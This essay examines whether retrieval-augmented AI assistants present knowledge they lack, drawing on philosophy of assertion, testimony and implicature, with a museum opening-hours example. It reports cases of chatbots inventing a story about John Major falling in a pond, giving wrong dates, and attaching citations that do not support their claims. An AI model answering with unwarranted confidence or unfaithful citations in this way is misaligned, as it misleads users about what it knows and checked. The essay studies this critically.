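# Whether AI assistants that answer from retrieved sources present knowledge they do not have

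## How assistants answer from sources, and what it means to present knowledge

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. A model can answer many questions from its training alone. The information it can reproduce this way is called parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Parametric memory is limited to what the training data covers and is patchy on obscure facts, so most assistants now look things up as well. The system fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The answer is usually fluent prose with links, and it reads much like one from a well-informed person who has researched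 the question.

A person who flatly tells a friend that a museum is open on Mondays implies that she knows it, or at least that she has decent reasons for thinking so. An assistant's answer may give the same impression. Whether it does, and whether the impression is accurate, depends partly on how the system produces the sentence and partly on what it means to present something as known.

### One question through a retrieval system

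Suppose someone asks an assistant in December 2026 whether the Centre Pompidou, the museum of modern art in Paris, is open on Mondays. The right answer is no. The Centre Pompidou announced in a press release of February 4, 2025 that its building would close that autumn for works due to last until 2030. Outlook Traveller's *This Museum In Paris Is Taking A Five-Year Break* reports that it closed on September 22.

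The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a page of developer documentation, gives the criteria for Claude. Claude searches for recent news, current prices and facts about organisations that might have changed. It answers directly when the request draws on "stable knowledge", such as mathematics or established facts. Opening hours might have changed, so the model writes a query, perhaps "Centre Pompidou opening hours Monday", and a search engine runs it. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches.

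The engine then has to rank passages. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, describes two standard ways to score a passage *d* against a question *x*. Sparse methods look for shared words and give more weight to rare ones. Dense methods turn the question and the passage into long lists of numbers and take the dot product of the two lists, which comes out high when the texts concern similar things. A formula called a softmax then converts the scores *s* into probabilities:

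p(d | x) = exp(s(x, d)) / Σ exp(s(x, d′))

The sum runs over all the candidate passages d′. Commercial search engines add many other signals, such as freshness. But the basic score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, so an outdated passage can still score highly.

The museum shows how this goes wrong. The hours section of Visit Paris Region's tourism page, *Centre Pompidou*, lists the building as open from 11 am to 10 pm every day except Tuesdays. Even if the page mentions the closure elsewhere, a system that cuts pages into short passages can retrieve the hours alone. Paris je t'aime's visitor page is another near match because the Maison Pompidou, the small exhibition and reading space it describes beside the building site, is also open every day except Tuesdays. The press release about the closure is the most important passage, but it looks the least like a timetable.

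Next, the system joins the question and the passages into a single prompt. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making citations more reliable, includes its prompt template. The template starts with an instruction to answer from the passages and ignore anything irrelevant in them, followed by the question and then the passages, each with a number and a title. The experiments use five passages per prompt. The instruction also includes this line: "Cite at least one passage in each sentence." The model is therefore prompted to add a citation to every sentence, whether or not a passage supports it.

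The model writes its answer from this prompt. If the passages include the press release and the model handles the dates correctly, it may write that the museum is closed for renovation until 2030. If they include only the hours listing, it will more likely write, "Yes, the Centre Pompidou is open on Mondays from 11 am." It could also confuse the museum with the Maison Pompidou next door and give the same "yes".

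The last component is the citation marks. Qian and colleagues distinguish two ways of making them. In intrinsic attribution, the model writes the marks as part of the answer's text. In extrinsic attribution, it drafts the answer first, and a separate program then looks for retrieved passages that match each statement. The user sees much the same thing either way. Google's documentation gives the example of a question about who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The model writes two sentences, one reporting that Spain beat England 2–1 and the other that this was Spain's record fourth title. Each has a mark that links a range of characters to a web address, Al Jazeera for the result and UEFA for the record. Google lists "Build user trust by showing the sources for the model's claims" among the benefits of such marks.

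### Where the words come from

The retrieved passages are only one influence on the text a model writes. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* describes RAG as a hybrid of parametric and retrieved knowledge, in which an already trained model computes the probability of each answer from the question and the retrieved document together. The Centre Pompidou kept its old hours for years, and a good deal of text from those years is probably in any large model's training data. The same sentence, "Yes, it is open on Mondays", could therefore come from the tourism page, from parametric memory, or from both, with the passage raising the probability of an answer the model was already likely to give.

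When retrieved text conflicts with what the model learned in training, the answer may follow either one. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists such conflicts, along with irrelevant passages, among the core challenges for RAG. The paper also studies a design in which the system converts retrieved documents into parameters and adds them to the model, with or without the original text in the prompt, so that looking something up is no longer clearly different from remembering it.

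An example in Anthropic's documentation illustrates how little a finished answer shows about where its information came from. Asked when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born, the model searches, finds his Wikipedia page and writes that he was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, citing that page. The system also returns a snippet of the cited text, which breaks off mid-sentence and includes the date but not the town. The town may have appeared later in the retrieved text, or the model may have supplied it from memory, as it easily could for someone so famous. Anthropic wrote the example to demonstrate a data format, so it doesn't matter which explanation is right. But a user who had the sentence and the link could not tell, and neither could a developer who had only the snippet.

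A user who opens a cited link can check whether the page contains the claim, but not whether the page influenced the answer. A citation can be accurate but unfaithful if the source was added after the model wrote the claim. The developer who runs the system can inspect more than the user can, but only within limits. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model writes code that filters the search results before they reach it, so it may have received only a fraction of the page it cites. Developers can also choose to omit the raw results from the response.

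### Assertion and the knowledge norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* starts by defining asserting something as claiming that it is the case, which separates asserting from asking, wishing, ordering and guessing. Philosophers disagree about what else it involves. In one long tradition, asserting also involves a commitment, which Neri Marsili's *The definition of assertion* (2024) breaks into two parts. The first is accountability, which means that others may fairly criticise the speaker if the claim turns out false. The second is discursive responsibility, which means that the speaker has to defend the claim or take it back if someone asks "Is that true?" or "Do you really know that?"

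Guesses show why the second part matters. If someone says "I guess the museum is open on Mondays" and is asked how she knows, she can reply that she doesn't and was only guessing. If she says "The museum is open on Mondays", she has to give a reason, though Marsili allows her to do so by passing responsibility to somebody whose word she relied on. The second part can also be present without the first. In a debating contest, a speaker must defend a thesis against every challenge, but nobody blames her if it is false. For Marsili, a full assertion needs both parts, and the speaker must also put the claim into words and present it as true, so hinting does not count.

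A flat assertion has no hedge and doesn't mention where the information comes from. The knowledge norm is a proposed rule for such assertions. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, states it as the rule that one must assert that *p* only if one knows that *p*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence for it, most of which comes from ordinary conversation. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. "How do you know?" is nearly always a fair response to an assertion, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing anything. A person who cannot answer "Is the museum open?" naturally says "I don't know", though the question was about the museum. Before a lottery draw, it seems wrong to tell someone flatly that her ticket will lose, however long the odds, and the obvious explanation is that one does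 not know it.

Critics reply that the rule is too strict. Suppose someone who is asked the time reads 4.35 off a café clock, unaware that it stopped days ago, and her answer happens to be right. She does not know the time, yet few people would say she did anything wrong in answering. Critics also doubt that the conversational evidence supports a rule about knowledge in particular. Good reasons seem to be enough to meet the challenge "How do you know?" And "Are you sure?" is just as natural a challenge, so the same argument would prove that speakers must be certain. Rival norms instead require truth, justification or certainty, or set a standard that varies with the stakes.

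For the museum question much of this dispute can stay open. A norm that demands justification asks for good grounds outright, and even the truth norm yields a derived requirement of evidence, since a speaker who aims to say only true things needs some way of telling which they are. There is also an older and weaker idea, going back to G. E. Moore, that a person who asserts something *represents herself* as knowing it, whether or not any rule requires her to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this idea can explain any conversational pattern that the norm explains. It is also the more useful one here. It concerns what an utterance gives the hearer to believe about the speaker, which is exactly what is in doubt when the words come from a machine. (A stronger version of the norm adds that knowing is also enough for proper assertion, and that is doubtful for a speaker who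 has a fact only at second hand.)

### Whether a teller must know

In philosophy, testimony occurs whenever one person tells another something, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. This section concerns testimony that lets the hearer learn something on the speaker's word. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or foreign cities came that way. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) sets out the natural picture of how this works, in which a speaker who has some piece of knowledge passes it to a hearer who lacks it.

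On that view, nobody can learn something from a teller who does not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a bakery. If Gretchen knows the bakery is closed and tells you so, you can come to know it too. If she has no reason to think it closed, but tells you so anyway and happens to be right, it is much less clear that you know. Defenders of this view, known as the transmission view, compare testimony to memory and say that I cannot remember today what I never knew.

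The best-known counterexample is Jennifer Lackey's case of Stella, a creationist who teaches biology to nine-year-olds. Stella does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she has read the textbooks, recognises that the evidence favours evolution and teaches it accurately. Her pupils believe her, and they seem to come to know something that Stella does not know, because she does not believe it. If so, whether listeners gain knowledge depends on the reliability of the teller's words, not on the teller's state of mind, and a machine that reports its sources reliably could pass on knowledge as well as Stella does.

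Some philosophers resist this conclusion for a different reason. They hold that telling is an act between persons, in which the speaker offers an assurance and invites the hearer to trust her. In Edward Hinchman's version, the speaker must intend the hearer to gain a reason for belief by recognising that intention. An assistant may have no such intentions. But eavesdroppers are a problem for this theory. Someone who overhears that the ice cream shop is open has received no assurance, yet she seems to learn as much as the person addressed.

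Robin Hill, who teaches computer science and philosophy at the University of Wyoming, applies these questions to chatbots in Communications of the ACM. She asks who the teller is when a chatbot answers, whether the chatbot knows or believes what it says, and whether its reply conveys anything beyond the statement itself. She answers yes to the last question, because the reply also tells the user what a lot of people say on the topic. That fits an assistant that works from a vast body of training text. An answer based on retrieval conveys less about what people say, since the answer about the museum may reflect a single tourism page.

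The dispute over testimony also shows that whether an answer gives someone knowledge is a separate question from whether it misrepresents the assistant. Suppose Lackey is right, and a traveller can learn from an assistant that the Centre Pompidou is closed although the assistant knows nothing. The answer is useful, but it may still misrepresent the assistant, just as Stella's pupils may well go home with a false idea of what their teacher believes.

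### What an answer conveys beyond its words

People routinely imply things they do not say. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) called this implicature. For example, a driver might tell a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she might reply that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but the driver will assume that, as far as she knows, it may well be open, because otherwise her remark would not help him. Grice's explanation is that conversation is normally cooperative. People expect one another to be relevant, to give as much information as the purpose needs, and not to say things without adequate evidence. The hearer works out what the speaker must think if she is meeting these expectations.

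A true statement can imply something false, as when the garage exists but shut down last year. A speaker can also cancel an implicature. "There's a garage round the corner, but I have no idea whether it's open" is coherent, and it gives the driver different expectations.

On Grice's account, an answer carries an implicature only if the speaker thinks that the hearer can work out what is implied. It is contested whether a language model thinks anything of the sort, so it is unclear whether an assistant's answers carry implicatures. But a user who treats the assistant as a cooperative informant will draw the usual inferences either way. She may take the link beside a sentence as a sign that something read the page and found the claim there, much as the driver takes the mention of a garage as a sign that it might be open.

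An answer to the museum question can therefore convey four different things:

- that the claim is true;
- that the assistant has good grounds for it;
- that the named source contains it;
- that the assistant read or checked something before answering.

An answer can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A model that answered "No, not on Mondays" because many museums close on Mondays would be right about the Centre Pompidou today, but only by luck. An answer that gives the old hours and links to the tourism page is false, even though the page lists those hours. An answer that correctly reports the closure but links to the hours listing is true, but the listing does not support it.

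Qian and colleagues measured a gap of this last kind. Their system normally uses a second model to remove statements that the retrieved passages do not support. When they switched that check off for one small model, Llama3-8B, on 948 ambiguous factual questions, the answers stayed about as correct as before, containing 41.6 percent of the expected facts in both cases. But the share of statements that their citations backed fell from 81 to 71 percent, a drop that a user could not have detected from how often the answers were right.

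Claims to have read or checked something need the most care, because the words are so ordinary. In Anthropic's example about Shannon, the answer opens with "Based on the search results", which is a modest description of what happened. "I checked the museum's website" would be inaccurate if the only passage in the prompt came from a tourist board. Even if the passage came from the museum's website, the system might only have read it, and "checked" suggests a further step, such as comparing the listed hours with the news of the closure. A bare link is vaguer than either phrase, and it would take experiments to find out how much users infer from it.

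The question is which of these four things an assistant's answer conveys, who is answerable for them, and how often they hold. The question is also one of degree, since wording can sound more or less confident than the evidence warrants. There are three competing views. The first is that a fluent, unhedged answer presents the assistant as having knowledge, or something close to it, that it does not have. The second is that the assistant claims nothing, because it is not the kind of thing that can make a claim, and any claim belongs to someone else, such as the company that runs it. The third is that an assistant that has retrieved the right passage can know what the passage reports, and can properly say so.

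## The view that the answer claims a standing the assistant lacks

The first of the three views is that an answer such as "Yes, the Centre Pompidou is open on Mondays from 11 am" gives the impression that the assistant knows this, and that the impression is wrong. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Someone who flatly asserts something represents herself as knowing it.
2. An assistant's fluent, unhedged answer to a factual question has the form of a flat assertion.
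3. The assistant lacks what knowing requires.
4. So the answer misrepresents the assistant as knowing.

The argument doesn't depend on the answer being false or on anyone intending to deceive. "No, it is closed until 2030" would misrepresent the assistant just as much if the assistant doesn't know that either. The argument also avoids most of the dispute over the knowledge norm, because its first step uses only Moore's weaker idea. Someone who thinks that assertions convey good grounds rather than knowledge can replace "knowing" with "having good grounds" throughout. That makes it harder to say what the assistant lacks, though, since a system that has just fetched the museum's press release seems to have some grounds.

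There is a gap between the first two steps. People who assert things represent themselves as knowing them, but an answer might look like an assertion without being one, and some philosophers hold that chatbots cannot assert at all. A defender can close the gap by asking what a user may reasonably conclude from the answer, which depends more on its form and setting than on the machine's inner nature. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, describes the form without calling the machine a speaker. If a user asks for the capital of France and ChatGPT answers "The capital of France is Paris", the sentence conveys that information whether or not the system intends anything. Fisher limits the point to prompts that seek facts; a user who asks for a short story doesn't expect reliable information.

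In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue that a chatbot's interface makes it seem to understand both the question and its own reply. Chatbots call themselves "I" and take follow-up questions, and ChatGPT's words appear one after another, almost as if someone were typing. The researchers argue that some users trust the system too much as a result. Their analysis is conceptual, and they allow that other users may not think of the system as human-like at all. In March 2023 one of the researchers asked Google Search and ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. Google's snippet gave 1503 and ChatGPT gave 1802, and a reader could not tell from the bare dates which was right.

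The view therefore depends mostly on the claim that the assistant doesn't know. Defenders of that claim have given three distinct reasons, and retrieval affects each differently.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a town that its people make it the wonderful place it is. He has no idea whether this is true and wants only to pass for sincere. Language Log's blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt on such a speaker: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The politician may be right about the town, but he misrepresents what he is doing when he speaks. The argument about assistants concerns a similar misrepresentation.

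The post takes its title from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They define bullshit as any utterance produced with indifference to its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, which soft bullshit lacks. They are confident that chatbots produce at least the soft kind. They argue that a chatbot without intentions cannot intend to convey truths, and that any intentions it does have come from its design, which is to produce humanlike text. Because true sentences are often likely ones, a chatbot will be right more often than chance, but the same is true of a good human bullshitter. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. A chatbot's function is to imitate someone with beliefs, which might count as an intention to deceive, but only on contested theories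 of mind.

However, a speaker who is indifferent to the truth may still know it. The politician may know that the townspeople are wonderful, and his indifference shows only that he would have said so anyway. This may be enough for the argument about assistants, because an answer that would have been the same whatever the facts does not come from knowledge, even if the system contains the right information. The claim about design is more doubtful. Developers now reward models for correct answers as well as for plausible text, and if design can give a chatbot the aim of sounding human, it can presumably also give it the aim of being right.

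Fisher agrees that chatbots resemble bullshitters but doubts that Frankfurt's analysis transfers to them so easily. Indifference may be a state of mind, which a mindless machine could not have. A thing without intentions also may not say anything at all, just as wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, likewise objects that the concept doesn't fit a system that is not an agent. Fisher therefore bases her definition on the system's procedure instead of its attitude. On this definition, a system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question with a statement that it has not assessed for truth or falsity. Ordinary next-word prediction includes no such assessment, so a plain chatbot bullshits by default, but it would stop if developers added one.

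Users may find it hard to tell whether an assistant has checked its answer, because a sensible answer is weak evidence that it did. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, with photographers on hand and a soaked but smiling Major. When she gave it the same prompt in November, it replied that there was no record of any such incident. It seemed to her that the system had started checking its answers, but she notes that other users were still getting false stories from similar prompts.

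Hicks, Humphries and Slater think retrieval doesn't solve the problem, because the system merely uses what it finds to make its text more convincing. They point out that in 2023 GPT-4 often failed to put problems in a form that Wolfram Alpha, a calculation program, could accept. That evidence is old, and using a tool badly doesn't show indifference to truth. Fisher, by contrast, thinks that a system has stopped bullshitting when it retrieves a statement and passes it on instead of generating one freely. The statement needn't be true or the source good, just as someone who believes a false story in a bad newspaper and repeats it is mistaken but isn't bullshitting.

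Most assistants fall somewhere between free generation and passing on a statement, since the retrieved passages and the model's training both shape the answer. Ranking passages by their resemblance to the question does not check whether the museum is open. A system meets Fisher's test more clearly if it quotes its source word for word or filters out unsupported statements, as Qian and colleagues' system does. Retrieval therefore weakens the charge of indifference, and a real checking step removes it, at least as Fisher defines indifference. But her test is easy to pass, since an answer that faithfully repeats the museum's old hours would pass even if the user then arrived to find the museum closed.

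### The signs by which readers judge a source

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, describes several ways people decide whether to believe a claim they come across online. They consider the source's reputation, whether it writes like an expert and whether the claim is plausible. They may also test the source on something they already know, or compare it with other sources. Magnus argues that chatbots frustrate all of these methods to some degree.

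The problem with style bears most directly on the argument. Someone who can write like a physicist usually knows some physics, so expert-sounding prose is a fair sign of knowledge in a person. But a language model learns the style from text, and Magnus argues that its style does not indicate knowledge. Tone is unreliable for a similar reason. People usually make it clear when they are guessing, but Magnus thinks a chatbot's confident or timid wording is independent of what it is claiming. Tests of stated confidence can check this empirical claim. A reader can still reject ridiculous answers as implausible, but she cannot safely accept an answer because it sounds reasonable and confident.

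Judging a source by its answers on a familiar topic can badly mislead a reader. Magnus tried ChatGPT 3.5 on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that appears in only a handful of papers. When he asked about the thesis first, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he began with the argument from inductive risk, a related and much better-known topic, it could answer well and then produce several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible. In one exchange it named the thesis's proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the thesis is named after James, Rudner and Douglas. A reader who knew about inductive risk, and trusted the chatbot because it got that right, would have been misled about the thesis.

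These problems for the reader don't by themselves show that the chatbot lacks knowledge, since an expert with no reputation and an odd manner may know a great deal. Magnus also makes two arguments that are more direct. The first is that knowledge normally requires belief, and chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so anyone who says that they know things has to explain what kind of knowledge they have. The second is that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no independent model of the world that the discourse is about.

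Magnus discusses some evidence against the second argument. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that their model was trained only on Othello games, while a chatbot also learns from debates about the game's history and criticism of Shakespeare's play, all of which can interfere when it recommends a move. This is a good reason to expect mistakes. But in giving it, Magnus concedes that training on text can produce a model of something other than text, so the argument better supports the claim that chatbots are unreliable than the claim that they have no knowledge at all.

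Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT without retrieval, and retrieval restores some of the signs they lack. Magnus says that accurate quotation and citation require the old-fashioned method of consulting records, which is roughly what a search step does. A reader who follows a link to the Centre Pompidou's press release can judge that page by its authority, as she would any other.

Other signs remain misleading. The prose is equally fluent whether the retrieved passages are excellent or useless. An assistant may be right about the Louvre's hours and wrong about the Pompidou's because it found a current page for one and an outdated page for the other, so a reader who tests it on a museum they know may still be misled about another. Several links beside one answer may look like independent confirmation, although they all came from a single search and some of the pages may be copied from others.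 How much retrieval helps therefore depends on whether the reader opens the links, and Magnus expects that people who consult a chatbot will often look no further.

### Grounds that others can inspect

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) turns the challenge "How do you know?" into a design rule for AI in high-stakes domains, where answers can affect, for example, health, liberty, legal status or public debate. A system may categorically assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, which sets out grounds that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". Jülich draws on the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement has no truth value until someone has proved or refuted it.

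A certificate states the claim and the evidence for it, along with its assumptions, scope, date and origin. An outside auditor must be able to check it. Jülich illustrates the rule with an imaginary minister who faces allegations of serious corruption over oil leases. The system gives the evidence for the allegation a score *s* between 0 and 1, and an outside authority sets the threshold that the score must reach, τ = 0.7. Instead of relying on one estimate of *s*, the system computes a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* that it can show to contain the score. The rule is then:

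- Asserted, if ℓ ≥ τ;
- Denied, if *u* < τ;
- Undetermined, in all other cases.

When the only evidence is press reports and leaked documents, the bounds are 0.42 and 0.81. An ordinary system might have estimated 0.73 and called the allegation likely. The threshold lies between the bounds, so under Jülich's rule the system returns Undetermined and gives the reason. After a congressional committee publishes internal correspondence and sworn testimony, the bounds move to 0.76 and 0.84, and the system may assert the allegation. Even then, Jülich would have it say that the allegation is warranted as of a certain date and under a stated standard, with the certificate attached, and would not let it write "Yes, the minister was corrupt."

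Under the rule for denials, bounds of 0.60 and 0.65 would also count as Denied, though evidence of that strength hardly justifies saying that the minister is innocent. The system could properly deny only that the case against him reaches the threshold.

Jülich also proves that systems cannot generally do without the third status. If a system answered yes or no to every question in its scope, with a valid certificate for each answer, running it would settle all those questions. So if the permitted methods cannot settle them all, a system that always answers yes or no must sometimes do so without adequate grounds. The same is true of an assistant that never declines to answer, however good its sources are.

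A system without a certificate may still have knowledge. Someone who walked past the closed museum this morning knows that it is closed, even if she can't prove it. Jülich accepts that the requirement is closer to a norm of justification than to Williamson's knowledge norm. The requirement therefore supports a variant of the four-step argument, in which a flat answer presents the assistant as having grounds it could produce on request. For a user deciding whether to take a drug, such grounds may matter more than whether the assistant strictly knows anything.

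Retrieval helps more with this worry than with the others, because it supplies documents that people can inspect. Jülich describes a retrieval system that splits an answer about the minister into separate claims. One claim is that a particular report contains a particular passage, which the system can certify by identifying the document and giving the excerpt and its location. Another is that a court register records a conviction for bribery. If the search finds no conviction, the system may deny that there is one only if it can show that the register is complete and that its rules for identifying people are sound. The claim that the whole record warrants calling the minister corrupt needs its own certificate.

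An ordinary citation provides only part of this. A link to the tourism page lets anyone confirm that the page lists Monday hours for the Centre Pompidou. It doesn't show that those hours are current, or that the system looked for a notice of closure. Opening hours aren't high-stakes, so Jülich's rule would not apply to them, but an answer about a drug dose could lack the same evidence.

The full scheme is still some way from practical use. The minister's bounds are invented, and Jülich concedes that strict bounds on the output of very large models tend to be too wide to settle anything, so real systems would need looser substitutes such as statistical guarantees. Answering Undetermined often might also drive frustrated users back to systems that always give an answer.

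### Encyclopedias, newsreaders and stock notices

An obvious objection is that, if the argument were right, far too much would count as misleading. An encyclopedia contains unqualified statements even though a book has no knowledge, and a newsreader may read out an item about interest rates that she doesn't understand. Neither misleads the public about who knows what.

Readers of an encyclopedia assume that whoever wrote an entry knew the subject or looked it up; they don't suppose that the book itself knows anything. Wikipedia is a harder case because its readers seldom know who wrote a page, and Magnus recalls a 2006 *New York Times* article about whether anyone could judge such a page credible. Magnus thinks that people partly got over this worry, but Wikipedia also changed some of its explicit policies to make misinformation harder to introduce. A newsreader relies on a newsroom, and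 her viewers understand that she is reading from a script. A model that fills a gap in its sources from memory is better compared to a newsreader who forgets a line and makes up an interest rate in the same steady voice, which would be misrepresenting herself.

The same distinction applies within retrieval. An assistant that quotes the Centre Pompidou's press release and names it is much like the newsreader, and the argument has little force against it. But when an assistant turns an old listing into "Yes, it is open on Mondays", the people who wrote the listing never judged that sentence to be true in December 2026.

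Another of Magnus's examples is more awkward for the argument. An online shop's website says that a product is out of stock, and Magnus believes it, as nearly everyone would. Perhaps no employee wrote that notice or even knows that the product has run out, yet the notice doesn't misrepresent anyone as knowing. So a defender of the argument can't insist that every unqualified statement must come from a person who knows it to be true. The notice is acceptable because it depends on the stock records in a fixed way and customers understand roughly what it reports. A general assistant, by contrast, answers almost any question in the same voice, whether from a web page or from memory, and its users often can't tell which. An assistant that answered only from a museum's own current timetable, and declined whenever the timetable had no entry, would be much closer to the shop's notice and hard to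 accuse of pretending to know.

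## The view that the assistant itself claims nothing

An online shop's out-of-stock notice doesn't present anyone as knowing anything, whether or not an employee wrote it. Some philosophers would extend this to assistants in general. They hold that an answer such as "Yes, the Centre Pompidou is open on Mondays from 11 am" looks like an assertion but isn't one, because an assistant cannot assert anything. The answer may be false and may spoil someone's trip, but it cannot misrepresent the assistant as knowing the opening hours, because only someone who asserts something presents herself as knowing it.

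Assistants do produce sentences that people understand and act on, so this view needs an account of what is missing.

### Description without sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it.

A fuel gauge has a descriptive function because its makers designed the needle to match the level in the tank. A language model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to continue text, has no such function. It continues a timetable, a joke or a ghost story with whatever is likely to come next, true or not. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that such a model fails the first requirement. But developers usually train models further, and some of this fine-tuning rewards correctness or "groundedness", which is roughly whether a source supports what the model writes.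 The outputs of a model tuned in this way may have the function of describing the world. An assistant trained to stick to retrieved pages is an obvious candidate. Hicks, Humphries and Slater concede less, since they think that a chatbot is designed only to produce humanlike text.

The requirement of sanctions comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. If a person keeps telling her friends false things, they stop believing her. In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Butlin and Viebahn say such a sanction might involve listeners keeping track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker being sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility being bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn apply the test to LaMDA, a language model from Google, and Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind. People can give these systems' outputs low ratings and feed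 the ratings back to them. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that this isn't bad for the systems, because they have no interests of their own.

The argument therefore depends on whether a sanction has to hurt. An assistant that sends a user to a closed museum may lose some of that user's trust, and developers can use bad ratings to change how it answers, so it at least partly meets the rest of the test. But a dying man who no longer cares about his credibility surely still asserts something when he tells his daughter where to find the deeds to the house. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that they require only the capacity to be sanctioned, and that he is still the kind of being for whom things can go badly. That reply keeps the requirement but makes its purpose less clear. If the point of sanctions is to keep assertions accurate, a system that changes in response to correction might serve that purpose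 just as well.

Marsili's definition of assertion, which involves discursive responsibility and accountability, gives a less clear-cut result. If a user asks "Is that true?", an assistant will usually give a reason or take the statement back, so it at least behaves like a speaker with discursive responsibility. It is less clear that the assistant can be accountable, because blaming it for a wrong answer seems pointless. In the abstract of a talk on machine communication, Marsili takes the pluralist position that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why people feel both that language models can assert and that they can't. Others have proposed an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". If pluralism is right, whether the assistant claims anything depends on which conception of claiming is used.

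### Cooperation and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that language models assert, but for a moral reason. The argument builds on Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the other party.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
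4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do.
5. A speaker has that ability only if she can be cooperative.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

The notion of respect comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, for whom respecting something means being disposed to give it proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer can respect an opponent's left hook this way without admiring it. Discursive respect means giving proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation. If a man asks a friend whether the Centre Pompidou is open on Mondays, she realises he is planning a visit and tries to get the answer right for him. She may add, without being asked, that it is closed until 2030.

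Almotahari argues that an assistant doesn't have discursive respect for its users, because they don't owe it respect in return. Respect within a joint activity calls for respect in return, and someone who benefits from a partner's consideration but shows none is "mooching". If an assistant had discursive respect for its users, they would therefore owe it respect.

Almotahari expects defenders of machine assertion to fall back on "quasi-assertion". They could grant that a model has no beliefs or intentions and still hold that its sentences pass on information in fundamentally the same way as a person's. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, give the example of an airport loudspeaker. They ask why an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since it has the same function and passengers learn from it for the same reason. Almotahari replies that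 if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, language models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge from the one people use in the best cases.

The moral argument is ingenious, but it infers what machines lack from the premise that people owe them nothing. Most people who are sure they owe an assistant nothing probably believe this because they already think it has no concern for anyone. Anyone who suspects that users might owe something to a considerate enough assistant will reject the premise. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for speech that transmits knowledge in a particularly direct and collaborative way, and accepts that this is partly a choice of terminology. An answer about the museum could fail to be an assertion in that sense and still be one in a looser sense.

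These arguments also raise a problem for anyone who uses them to defend assistants against the charge of presenting knowledge they lack. When people trust someone's flat statement, they rely partly on her having something to lose if she is wrong and partly on her trying to get things right for them. Butlin and Viebahn argue that assistants have nothing to lose, and Almotahari argues that they don't try in the relevant sense. If both are right, a user who trusts an assistant as she would trust a person is relying on safeguards that aren't there, which is close to the original complaint.

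### Make-believe

Mallory (2023) goes further in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holding that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning. He thinks nearly every major theory of what gives words meaning implies this. Some theories require the right causal or social links between a speaker's words and the things they refer to. Others ground meaning in the speaker's intentions, beliefs or commitments, which chatbots rarely have in any traditional sense. Still others require the speaker to follow conventions, and on one account, following a convention requires having the option of doing otherwise.

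Yet people learn things from chatbots. Someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has in some sense gained knowledge. Mallory wants to explain how this can happen when the word means nothing coming from Siri.

Mallory's explanation draws on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object whose real features help determine what the players should imagine. A banana can be Brutus's dagger even though it wasn't grown for that purpose. Text can also be a prop, even if nobody wrote it. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which people could still enjoy. Mallory says that users similarly treat a chatbot as a character speaking to them, and that its outputs are "fictionally meaningful".

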